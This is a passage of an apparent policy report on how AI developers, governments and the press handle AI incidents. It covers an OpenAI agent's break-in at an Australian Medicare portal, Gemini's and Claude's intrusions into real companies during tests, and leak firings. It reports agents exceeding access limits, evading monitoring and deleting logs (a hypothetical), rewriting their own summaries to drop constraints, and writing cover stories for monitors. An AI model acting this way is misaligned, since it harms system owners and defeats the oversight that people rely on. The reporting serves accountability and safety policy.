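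The remaining possibility is deception. An agent has not deceived anyone merely by entering an unsecured system, but it may well have if it disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring or deleted the logs. The developer would then have to consider whether this behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is easier to argue if the agent has just broken into a real company's systems than if it cheated on a puzzle.

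The exception for tests covers evaluations designed to provoke the model into deceiving its developer, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the developer shouldn't be able to rely on the exception merely because the agent was in a test. If the engineers had instructed the agent to avoid detection, however, as a human tester might in a realistic exercise, the developer could say that it had asked for this behaviour.

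The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, because their definitions match California's. If the engineers already had evidence of the deception on Monday morning, reports would be due in both states by Thursday 4 March, and in California by 16 March. RAISE might not apply if the agent was unreleased and the developer had built and run it only in California.

New York might have received a report of the break-in under the earlier version of its law. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a "safety incident" in that version as including an event that suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The break-in fits that description quite well. Lawmakers dropped that definition when they adopted California's, which made the two states' laws more consistent but also made this kind of warning optional.

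In Europe, the Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks. The developer could argue that a break-in with little lasting damage is not a serious incident, unless the files contained personal data and the intrusion breached fundamental-rights duties. But the Code's five-day deadline specifically includes cyberattacks, so for a signatory whose model is already on the European market, the more natural reading is that the report is due by 6 March.

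The duty to report is less certain if the model has not been released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that gets out of a laboratory by accident doesn't clearly fall under either the exclusion or the exception. The Code's signatories would still find it hard to justify not reporting the incident, because they have agreed to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including development.

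| Law | Break-in without deception | Agent also hid its actions from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report required | Report required if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York | No report required | As in California, if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois | No report required | As in California |
| EU | Probably yes for a Code signatory with a released model; unclear for an unreleased one | The same |

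The states might still learn of the break-in in other ways. The company whose servers the agent entered could use California's public portal, though it would have to explain why the event qualified without having seen the developer's logs. The developer should also consider the break-in in its next assessment of internal-use risks, and it must send Cal OES a summary of that assessment. If the developer had promised in its published framework to keep such tests isolated, it may have violated SB 53 by failing to do so, even though the escape itself was not reportable.

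### Federal proposals to replace the state duties

The state laws could be short-lived if Congress overrides them. Mondaq writes that RAISE is in tension with the Trump administration's push for one comprehensive federal law instead of a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that Hochul first signed RAISE only days after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but overturning one would still take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

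Congress has considered blocking state AI laws more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, had argued that conflicting state rules would slow American companies competing with China. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium because it would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

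In 2026, Reuters reported Senate talks on a narrower measure. It would probably block the incident-reporting duties in all three states, since the senators were discussing commitments to prevent catastrophes. Congress does not seem to have passed the measure, and developers are preparing for the January deadlines.

When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he argued against waiting for a federal one. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. He might well accept a federal law that contained the same duties.

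The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak when applied to incident reports. After a critical safety incident, a developer could have to notify four offices in three states under two deadlines. That is a nuisance, but the definitions match and the reports' contents are almost the same, so a company could write one page within 72 hours and send it to all four offices.

To avoid duplicate work, each of the three state laws also lets a developer choose to comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if the state accepts that rule and it is at least as strict as the state's own. California does not require the federal rule to provide for reports to the state, so Cal OES could stop receiving them. New York would still get a copy of every report at the same time as the federal authorities. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, which makes its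 conditions the hardest of the three to meet.

A federal law that set its own reporting duty could therefore simplify compliance without leaving officials less informed. If a federal law only blocked state laws, a developer might have to report a death to EU authorities within ten days but owe no report to any American authority under an AI law.

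## How developers and governments correspond

Australia has no mandatory reporting scheme for cybersecurity incidents caused by AI. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, the company decided for itself when to tell the government and whom to contact. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in nine days later.

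The website was a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, also ran the portal. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, built a timeline from these documents. Outsiders rarely see correspondence like this, and here they can follow parts of it almost hour by hour, at least on the government's side.

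### From the portal to the Prime Minister

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June, while the later timeline dates it to 19 June. Both are right, because it happened between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September in Australia, which was 9 September at the company's headquarters. The dates that follow are Australian unless the event took place elsewhere.

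OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to rely on published statistics, but had trouble finding the figures and got into parts of the portal that are closed to the public. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed at the time.

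After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. The table shows how long each later step took.

| Step | Date and time in eastern Australia | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | Friday 19 June, 4–5am | |
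| OpenAI's security team has a record of the break-in | By Wednesday 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | Thursday 10 September, 2.42am | 29 days |
| Agency staff find the email | Friday 11 September, 2.12pm | 35½ hours |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | Tuesday 15 September, 6pm | 4 days |
| The minister's senior advisers get a briefing | Thursday 17 September | 2 days |
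| The Prime Minister's office hears | Saturday 19 September | 2 days |
| The Prime Minister tells the public | Thursday 24 September | 5 days |

The sequence took 97 days. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for 54 of them, and for at least another 29 it knew but had not told Australia. The government accounts for the last two weeks.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about OpenAI's share of the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

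### Where the government lost time

Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The email had arrived at 2.42am on Thursday. Staff checking the inbox every day should have seen it that day, so either they missed it or nobody checked.

They began triage on Friday afternoon but, according to the timeline, started testing OpenAI's claim only on Monday. Analysts from the agency's round-the-clock security operations centre joined them that night. On Tuesday the team confirmed the weakness with help from the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into its own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, heard at 5.26pm, and the portal went offline about half an hour later. It had stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's warning, and anyone else who knew of the weakness could have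 tried to use it during that time.

The team rated the incident "low" in impact, and this seems to have determined how quickly it was handled for the rest of the week. On Wednesday the agency decided that Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, would tell Gallagher's office about it at a regular catch-up the next day. Gallagher then asked for an urgent formal meeting. A written submission prepared for her on Friday evening still described the impact as low and found no regulatory implications.

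The rating was fair given the data involved. The portal held statistics for researchers, and nobody has found evidence that the agent saw a patient's records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later also called the impact relatively minor. But the case was unusual because a foreign company's AI had entered a government system without anyone telling it to, and a rating based on lost data doesn't reflect that. A minister would want to know about the entry quickly even if the agent had copied nothing of value.

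The AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in the year to deal with this sort of problem, heard about this one only on Saturday 19 September. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had involved the institute, and said people would ask when it was told. McDonald replied that the agency had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. The institute's general manager contacted him soon afterwards. Apparently nobody had a contact list that included the institute.

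OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The ASD contacted the company's Australian staff on Wednesday 16 September, and the next day helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for Tuesday 22 September. The call was scheduled for 12 days after the offer, although Services Australia spoke to OpenAI several times in between.

### A tip from the party that broke in

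OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" it had found while reviewing its models' activity. The email read much like one a researcher might send after coming across a fault in someone else's website.

OpenAI has a policy for messages of that kind. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers faults that OpenAI finds in other people's software through research, code review and its own use of the products. OpenAI says it will generally follow the recipient's own procedure for receiving vulnerability reports, prefers security mailboxes, and keeps its first report private. A security engineer reviews each finding before it goes out. The policy sets no strict timetable for publication. The email fits the policy closely, though it isn't clear that the security team was following it.

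These rules are sensible for someone who has only found a fault, because the owner can decide how urgent it is, but they are poorly suited to someone who has entered the system. The owner then needs to know what the intruder read, what it changed and whether it could come back, and may need lawyers and ministers as well as engineers. OpenAI's email disclosed that a model had read internal files and written a small test file. But it came as a vulnerability report to an inbox for such reports, and Services Australia treated it as one, spending days on whether the weakness was real before considering who else in government should know.

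The email also seems to have been wrong, or at least incomplete, about whether the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords, keys and similar means of access. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of this. The submission prepared for Gallagher eight days later, the minister's first written account of the break-in, relied on OpenAI's word and repeated the claim. But OpenAI's statement from late September, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's review may have found more in the meantime, or the two teams may have used the word differently.

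OpenAI had a more direct way to raise the matter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September, nearly three weeks after the security team had recorded the break-in, but the subject did not come up. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, does not establish whether Altman knew about the break-in by then. If he did not, the company also had an internal reporting problem, because nobody had briefed him before he met the deputy leader of an affected country.

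Antena 3 also reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the five-paragraph email, though people checked the final text. The use of AI matters less than the choice of address. Australian politicians noticed it mostly because an OpenAI executive had told them days earlier that he didn't think the company had used AI for the email, and promised to check.

### What OpenAI told the inquiry

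The executive was Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI had already apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon apologised again and gave the committee two explanations.

The first concerned the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He admitted that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told them much sooner.

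Developers have good reason to check before warning a government of a break-in, because a false report wastes the time of people handling real ones. But OpenAI took at least four weeks, and its email still appears to have had the credentials wrong. Services Australia then needed several more days to confirm the weakness, work it could have started in August. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company deserves credit for sending it, but the agency's reliance on that warning makes the four weeks harder to excuse.

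Kwon also explained the choice of address, saying in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is plausible and consistent with the email's wording. When a committee member suggested that OpenAI should have gone directly to ministers, Kwon agreed.

OpenAI now intends to notify affected organisations before it fully understands what has happened, and to work out the rest with them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that it promised regular updates. Kwon also spoke of using the right channels so that several parts of a government hear at once. As evidence that the new approach works, he said OpenAI had recently told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is far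 better than 83 days, but much of the improvement may come from detection. OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet improperly, so staff no longer have to find a break-in weeks later in old records.

Notifying early will be harder at the scale OpenAI faces. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. At the time of the hearing, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, using its own models to review much of it. Some early warnings will turn out to be mistaken, and each one has to reach somebody who can act on it. The search goes back only to November 2025, but OpenAI has published a case of misbehaviour from October 2025, so the search may miss older break-ins.

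Australia has also set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents, and Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, more secure website. The government is considering making reports of such incidents mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Even with a reporting duty, the government would still depend on what developers choose to say. When the break-in became public, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI gave a less reassuring account of two of them. It said a system belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau had returned internal configuration details and logs. OpenAI couldn't tell whether its agents should have been able to reach some of the information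 they retrieved from the Victorian health department. It had found no access to individual crime or medical records at either agency.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, while Services Australia was still deciding how to brief its minister. The framework covers what OpenAI tells the public about misalignment, which it defines as model behaviour that does not fit the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, including behaviour that harms nobody.

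OpenAI had been under pressure over incidents it had kept quiet about. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, which the company disclosed only after Reuters reported on it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company conceded that its disclosures in general had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

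Under the framework, a case goes through these stages:

1. Any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment and ask OpenAI to publish it.
2. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes this step.
3. Investigators work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public.
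4. The case goes onto one of three tracks, depending on how much more investigation it needs.

According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days any case that is ready for disclosure, and within 12 any case that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases go onto a slow track, which has no set timetable and may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review.

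The fast tracks suit most of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework. In one, a model in training rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. Researchers elsewhere can learn from such cases, and publication doesn't have to wait weeks for someone to repair a server.

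OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case, also a break-in, would almost certainly have gone there too. If the two shorter limits had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 20 or 28 August, both before Altman met Marles. The slow track would have allowed it to wait as long as it did.

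OpenAI has a good reason not to promise quick publication in these cases, since an early report could lead other attackers to a system that is still open. That reason does not apply to a private warning to the system's owner. The framework would be stronger if it gave investigators a fixed number of days to send that warning, regardless of publication. Three weeks later, Kwon promised immediate notice, which goes some way towards this. The promise does not specify when in an investigation OpenAI considers that it knows enough to notify anyone.

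The framework's first effect in Canberra was to alarm officials. On 18 September an employee in Gallagher's office read about the six-day and 12-day limits and asked McDonald whether either applied to the Medicare case. He said he would contact OpenAI, and later texted that he would ask it to agree to publish nothing about the break-in without mutual consent. A government can reasonably ask for time to secure a system, but the portal had been offline for three days by then, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready to.

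OpenAI's staff decide which cases to investigate and publish, so outsiders can't tell what they leave out. The company also warns against using the reports to judge how often its models misbehave. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and says it is working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* disputes the company's claim that no clear standard for reporting misalignment existed, noting that OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has its own deadlines for serious incidents. The objection is fair for break-ins but weaker for a model that edits its own summaries. That behavior would probably not count as a serious incident under the Code, and OpenAI would otherwise have no obligation to mention it.

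### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed these breaches on 30 July. They happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test. The Medicare case took about as long to become public.

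That similarity is little evidence of which company treated its victims better. The fairest measure would be the time between a developer learning of a break-in and telling the affected organisation, because the developer controls that interval. For Medicare it was at least 29 days. The interval can't be calculated from the date of Anthropic's public disclosure for any of its three cases, because the company could have contacted the organisations well before then. Late publication is common. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all recently reported misalignment incidents months after they occurred.

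Anthropic also gave evidence in Sydney on 6 October. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. The committee could not independently check this, but it could compare the two developers' answers because both had to reply to the same question in public.

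### When the government writes first

A government that writes first can choose the questions and the deadline. In August 2026 the European Commission sent AI developers binding requests for information under the EU AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance.

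In each request for information, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The company faces the same maximum fine for ignoring a request as for failing to report a serious incident. If the information it receives is not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model.

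A developer that receives such a request can't treat it as a technical tip or leave it in a mailbox. But officials have to know what to ask for. A request for records of every time an agent left its test environment might have uncovered the Medicare break-in, if OpenAI had searched its old records by then, but a request for the company's safety documentation probably would not have.

An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can demand documents and written answers from a company, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. It generally keeps this material confidential while it investigates, so the public may not learn what the developers told it unless the agency sues or settles.

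Police and courts usually want information about one user, such as account details or conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish procedures for these requests, which normally require a subpoena, a warrant or a similar legal order, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life. The procedures protect users from casual searches of their conversations, but they help police only once officers have a reason to ask about a particular person.

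### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violations of the company's rules on violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the Canadian police, who had no reason to ask about it. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

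O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter dated 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, from what the reviewers could see at the time, they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting the police. The letter does not describe what the user had typed, so readers can't judge from it whether the reviewers applied that threshold properly.

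After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that the same person had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It passed this account to the police when it found it. OpenAI's review of the first account had led only to a ban, which did not keep the person off ChatGPT, and the company had told nobody outside about that account.

OpenAI has since relaxed its threshold for referrals, a change it had already been working on for several months with specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now treat a risk as imminent even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rules, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

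If OpenAI changed its criteria some months before the letter, the new rules may already have existed when the attack took place. They could have helped only if someone had rechecked the accounts that reviewers had banned but not reported under the old rules. O'Leary does not mention any such review. It would be a large job, but it would cover only accounts that both a machine and a person had already flagged.

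A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe frightening thoughts because they want help. If OpenAI reported all of them, the police would have too many cases to follow up, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot or anyone else. The company offered to work with the Canadian government on assessing whether a risk is credible and imminent, and on being more open about its reports to the police. It did not commit to publishing how many accounts it refers, or how many its reviewers consider referring but do not.

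At the ministers' request, OpenAI also agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. These should save time once the company decides to make a referral. They would not have changed anything in June 2025, because reviewers had decided against making one.

The following September, OpenAI did decide to tell the Australian government, but its message went to an inbox that staff checked at most once a day. OpenAI's arrangement with Canada covered only Canadian police and only the risk of violence by users, so it gave the security team in San Francisco no better address for reporting a break-in by one of OpenAI's own models.

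## Press inquiries and public statements by staff

Australian politicians questioned an OpenAI executive in person, but journalists usually have to send their questions to a press office, and the company can decline to answer. A reporter normally writes to the press address, says what she plans to publish and sets a deadline. Someone in communications then finds the colleagues who know the facts. Engineers explain what happened, lawyers check whether an answer could lead to a lawsuit or reveal private details about an employee, and a senior manager may approve the wording. Other large companies handle press inquiries in much the same way, but safety questions are harder to answer than most because engineers may need weeks to reconstruct what a model did, and the reporter may give them a day.

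The most useful answers come from a named person who knows the subject. When the Wall Street Journal asked Google about break-ins by its Gemini model in September 2026, Heather Adkins, the company's vice president of security engineering, gave the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to an Axios report in November through unnamed spokespeople. OpenAI's research leaders have also posted a statement on X about the three safety researchers the company fired in October. Sometimes companies don't respond, as when Fortune (2024) contacted OpenAI for an article about departures among its safety researchers.

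Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could appropriately publish. This is one former employee's account from two years ago, but any developer could have the same problem if the people who protect its reputation also have a say in what its researchers write about risks.

### The Gemini break-ins

In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, set Gemini the exercise of retrieving information from a fictional company's software. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that Irregular had unintentionally left internet access available. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's service. It also searched the web for the company's name, found other companies'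 credentials in public repositories and used them to enter more systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, and Meta was publicly discussing its case in August. Google told the three companies and, according to a spokesperson, the authorities, but not the public. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports, citing the Journal, that Google disclosed the break-ins only after the newspaper asked about them. Google confirmed them on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

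Google said that the break-ins had caused no harm and so did not warrant public disclosure, and it compared them to a bug bounty. The comparison partly holds, because Gemini stopped and the owners learned of their systems' weaknesses. But a bug bounty invites people to test a company's systems within set limits, and nothing suggests that the three owners had invited Gemini. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks. If he is right, that would be worth knowing even if the attacks caused no harm.

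Google could have given a fairly favourable account of the intrusions. It says Gemini ended each one after realising that the systems were real, whereas the Journal reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting as much. Other developers might have learned from this difference, but outsiders can't easily check it because the Axios, Reuters and Bloomberg reports don't name the three companies affected. In the Reuters report, carried by Business Standard as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Adkins says Google made sure the companies knew but does not say when.

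If the Journal had not asked, the public would probably not have learned in September about Gemini's break-ins, and might never have. People would have known that Irregular's tests had gone wrong with three other developers' models, and might have concluded that Google's had behaved better. California's reporting requirement would not have corrected that impression, because the state keeps incident reports confidential. The three companies that were broken into could have disclosed it themselves, but businesses rarely publicize breaches caused by a guessed password.

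Google's security staff already knew of the danger when the question came, and Irregular says it had fixed the known problems weeks earlier. The Journal informed the public, as Reuters had done when it reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

### Staff who speak under their own names

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in early September. He wrote that the people building AI genuinely thought it might "kill us all by the end of the decade". On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports his view that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He said developers can't prevent models from forming their own goals or reliably stop them from acting on those goals, and he suggested slowing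 work on the most advanced models.

The incident he cited, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. His testimony mattered because he had worked at two of the leading developers and was willing to say publicly how dangerous he thought their work was. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Journal article, adds that METR's report on the attack had shaken him days before he resigned. An outside investigation of one company therefore helped prompt a warning from an employee of another.

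In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an October essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. According to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware, he felt that he should have stayed and fought for change but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

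In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had done both that autumn. The reply does not address Robinson's complaint that staff rush from one launch to the next, which would be hard to settle in two sentences.

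Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* notes that critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. This is a fair objection to a forecast of extinction by 2030, but a weaker one to Robinson's claims about how OpenAI prepares a launch. Other employees could confirm or dispute those claims, though they might have to reveal confidential details to do so.

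Companies let their staff express a good deal of opinion in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reproduces both posts. OpenAI fired the two men about three weeks later. It says their opinions were not the reason, and the timing alone doesn't show whether they were.

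An employee can often say how worried she is but not describe the test result that worried her, so readers get a strong opinion with little of the evidence they need to judge it.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Anonymous sources can reveal more, as in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely.

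Some of this fits the known fact that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. But interviews with more than two dozen sources in and around two large companies can't establish how many employees share these fears. Readers also can't tell which sources saw the tests themselves and which heard about them from colleagues.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, confirmed or denied that models had deceived their monitors. Anthropic is right about internal models, and its point counts against keeping the most capable models inside the companies, a solution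 some people favour.

Politicians reacted quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. Employees who testified publicly would have to give up the anonymity that probably made them willing to talk.

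### What publicity can change

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies need more pressure from journalists, expert critics and their own staff because governments may act too slowly. He thinks the pressure works partly because many employees want to do the right thing and partly because companies fear losing them.

One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have barred states from requiring AI companies to report incidents or publish safety plans, which would have undone most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it online. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin considers the promised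 changes too small because states apparently still couldn't halt a dangerous model.

Wiblin is campaigning for more of this pressure, so he has reason to choose cases where it worked. Still, the episode shows how a leaked document can do more than an anonymous warning. Critics could read the clauses for themselves and Anthropic had to defend particular wording, whereas Mills' sources gave readers nothing similar to examine.

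Coverage is also uneven, because an AI that hacks three companies makes a better story than a safety mailbox that nobody reads, even if the mailbox allows more harm in the long run. Journalists can't compel a company to fix a problem, and they may move on before it does. A listed company has a further reason to care about bad publicity, since it may lower the share price. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below the price at its stock market launch for the first time, in premarket trading. The report may or may not have caused the fall, but investors' reactions could make a company more cautious about both what it builds and what it tells reporters.

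### How OpenAI investigates leaks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists leaks to the media as Misconduct, and the company was looking for leakers well before it adopted the current version. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes an early 2024 advertisement for an "insider risk investigator". That April, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

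The firings of October 2026 followed a 1 September report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak. According to Mint's reprint, its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the investigators suspected of passing on the information. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

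The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny giving its secrets to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning. Greenblatt was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details.

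In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, not of supplying The Information's story. The search for a reporter's source led OpenAI to dismiss people whose known contacts were with safety researchers. Employees who have never spoken to a journalist may reasonably worry that they could be dismissed in a future search.

Developers still have serious reasons to punish leaks. The design of a model is among their most valuable secrets, and people other than competitors want it too. The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Anthropic is giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but it restricts what its employees can tell them about model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Secrecy can also serve safety. Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that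 nobody can monitor, and a detailed leak about such a design could help rivals copy it. Financial Express quotes OpenAI's research leaders as saying that their work requires a high degree of trust.

These reasons justify secrecy about designs, model weights and unfixed vulnerabilities. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a company skipped a test or that its model broke into someone else's server, since knowing this would help a competitor very little. Yet an employee can lose her job for giving a reporter either kind of information, and California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press. A policy that treated the two differently would let a company protect its designs without suppressing evidence of its mistakes.

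Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, so that employees assigned to help an investigation know beforehand what they may say and which messaging app they may use.

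## Boards, compliance officers and auditors

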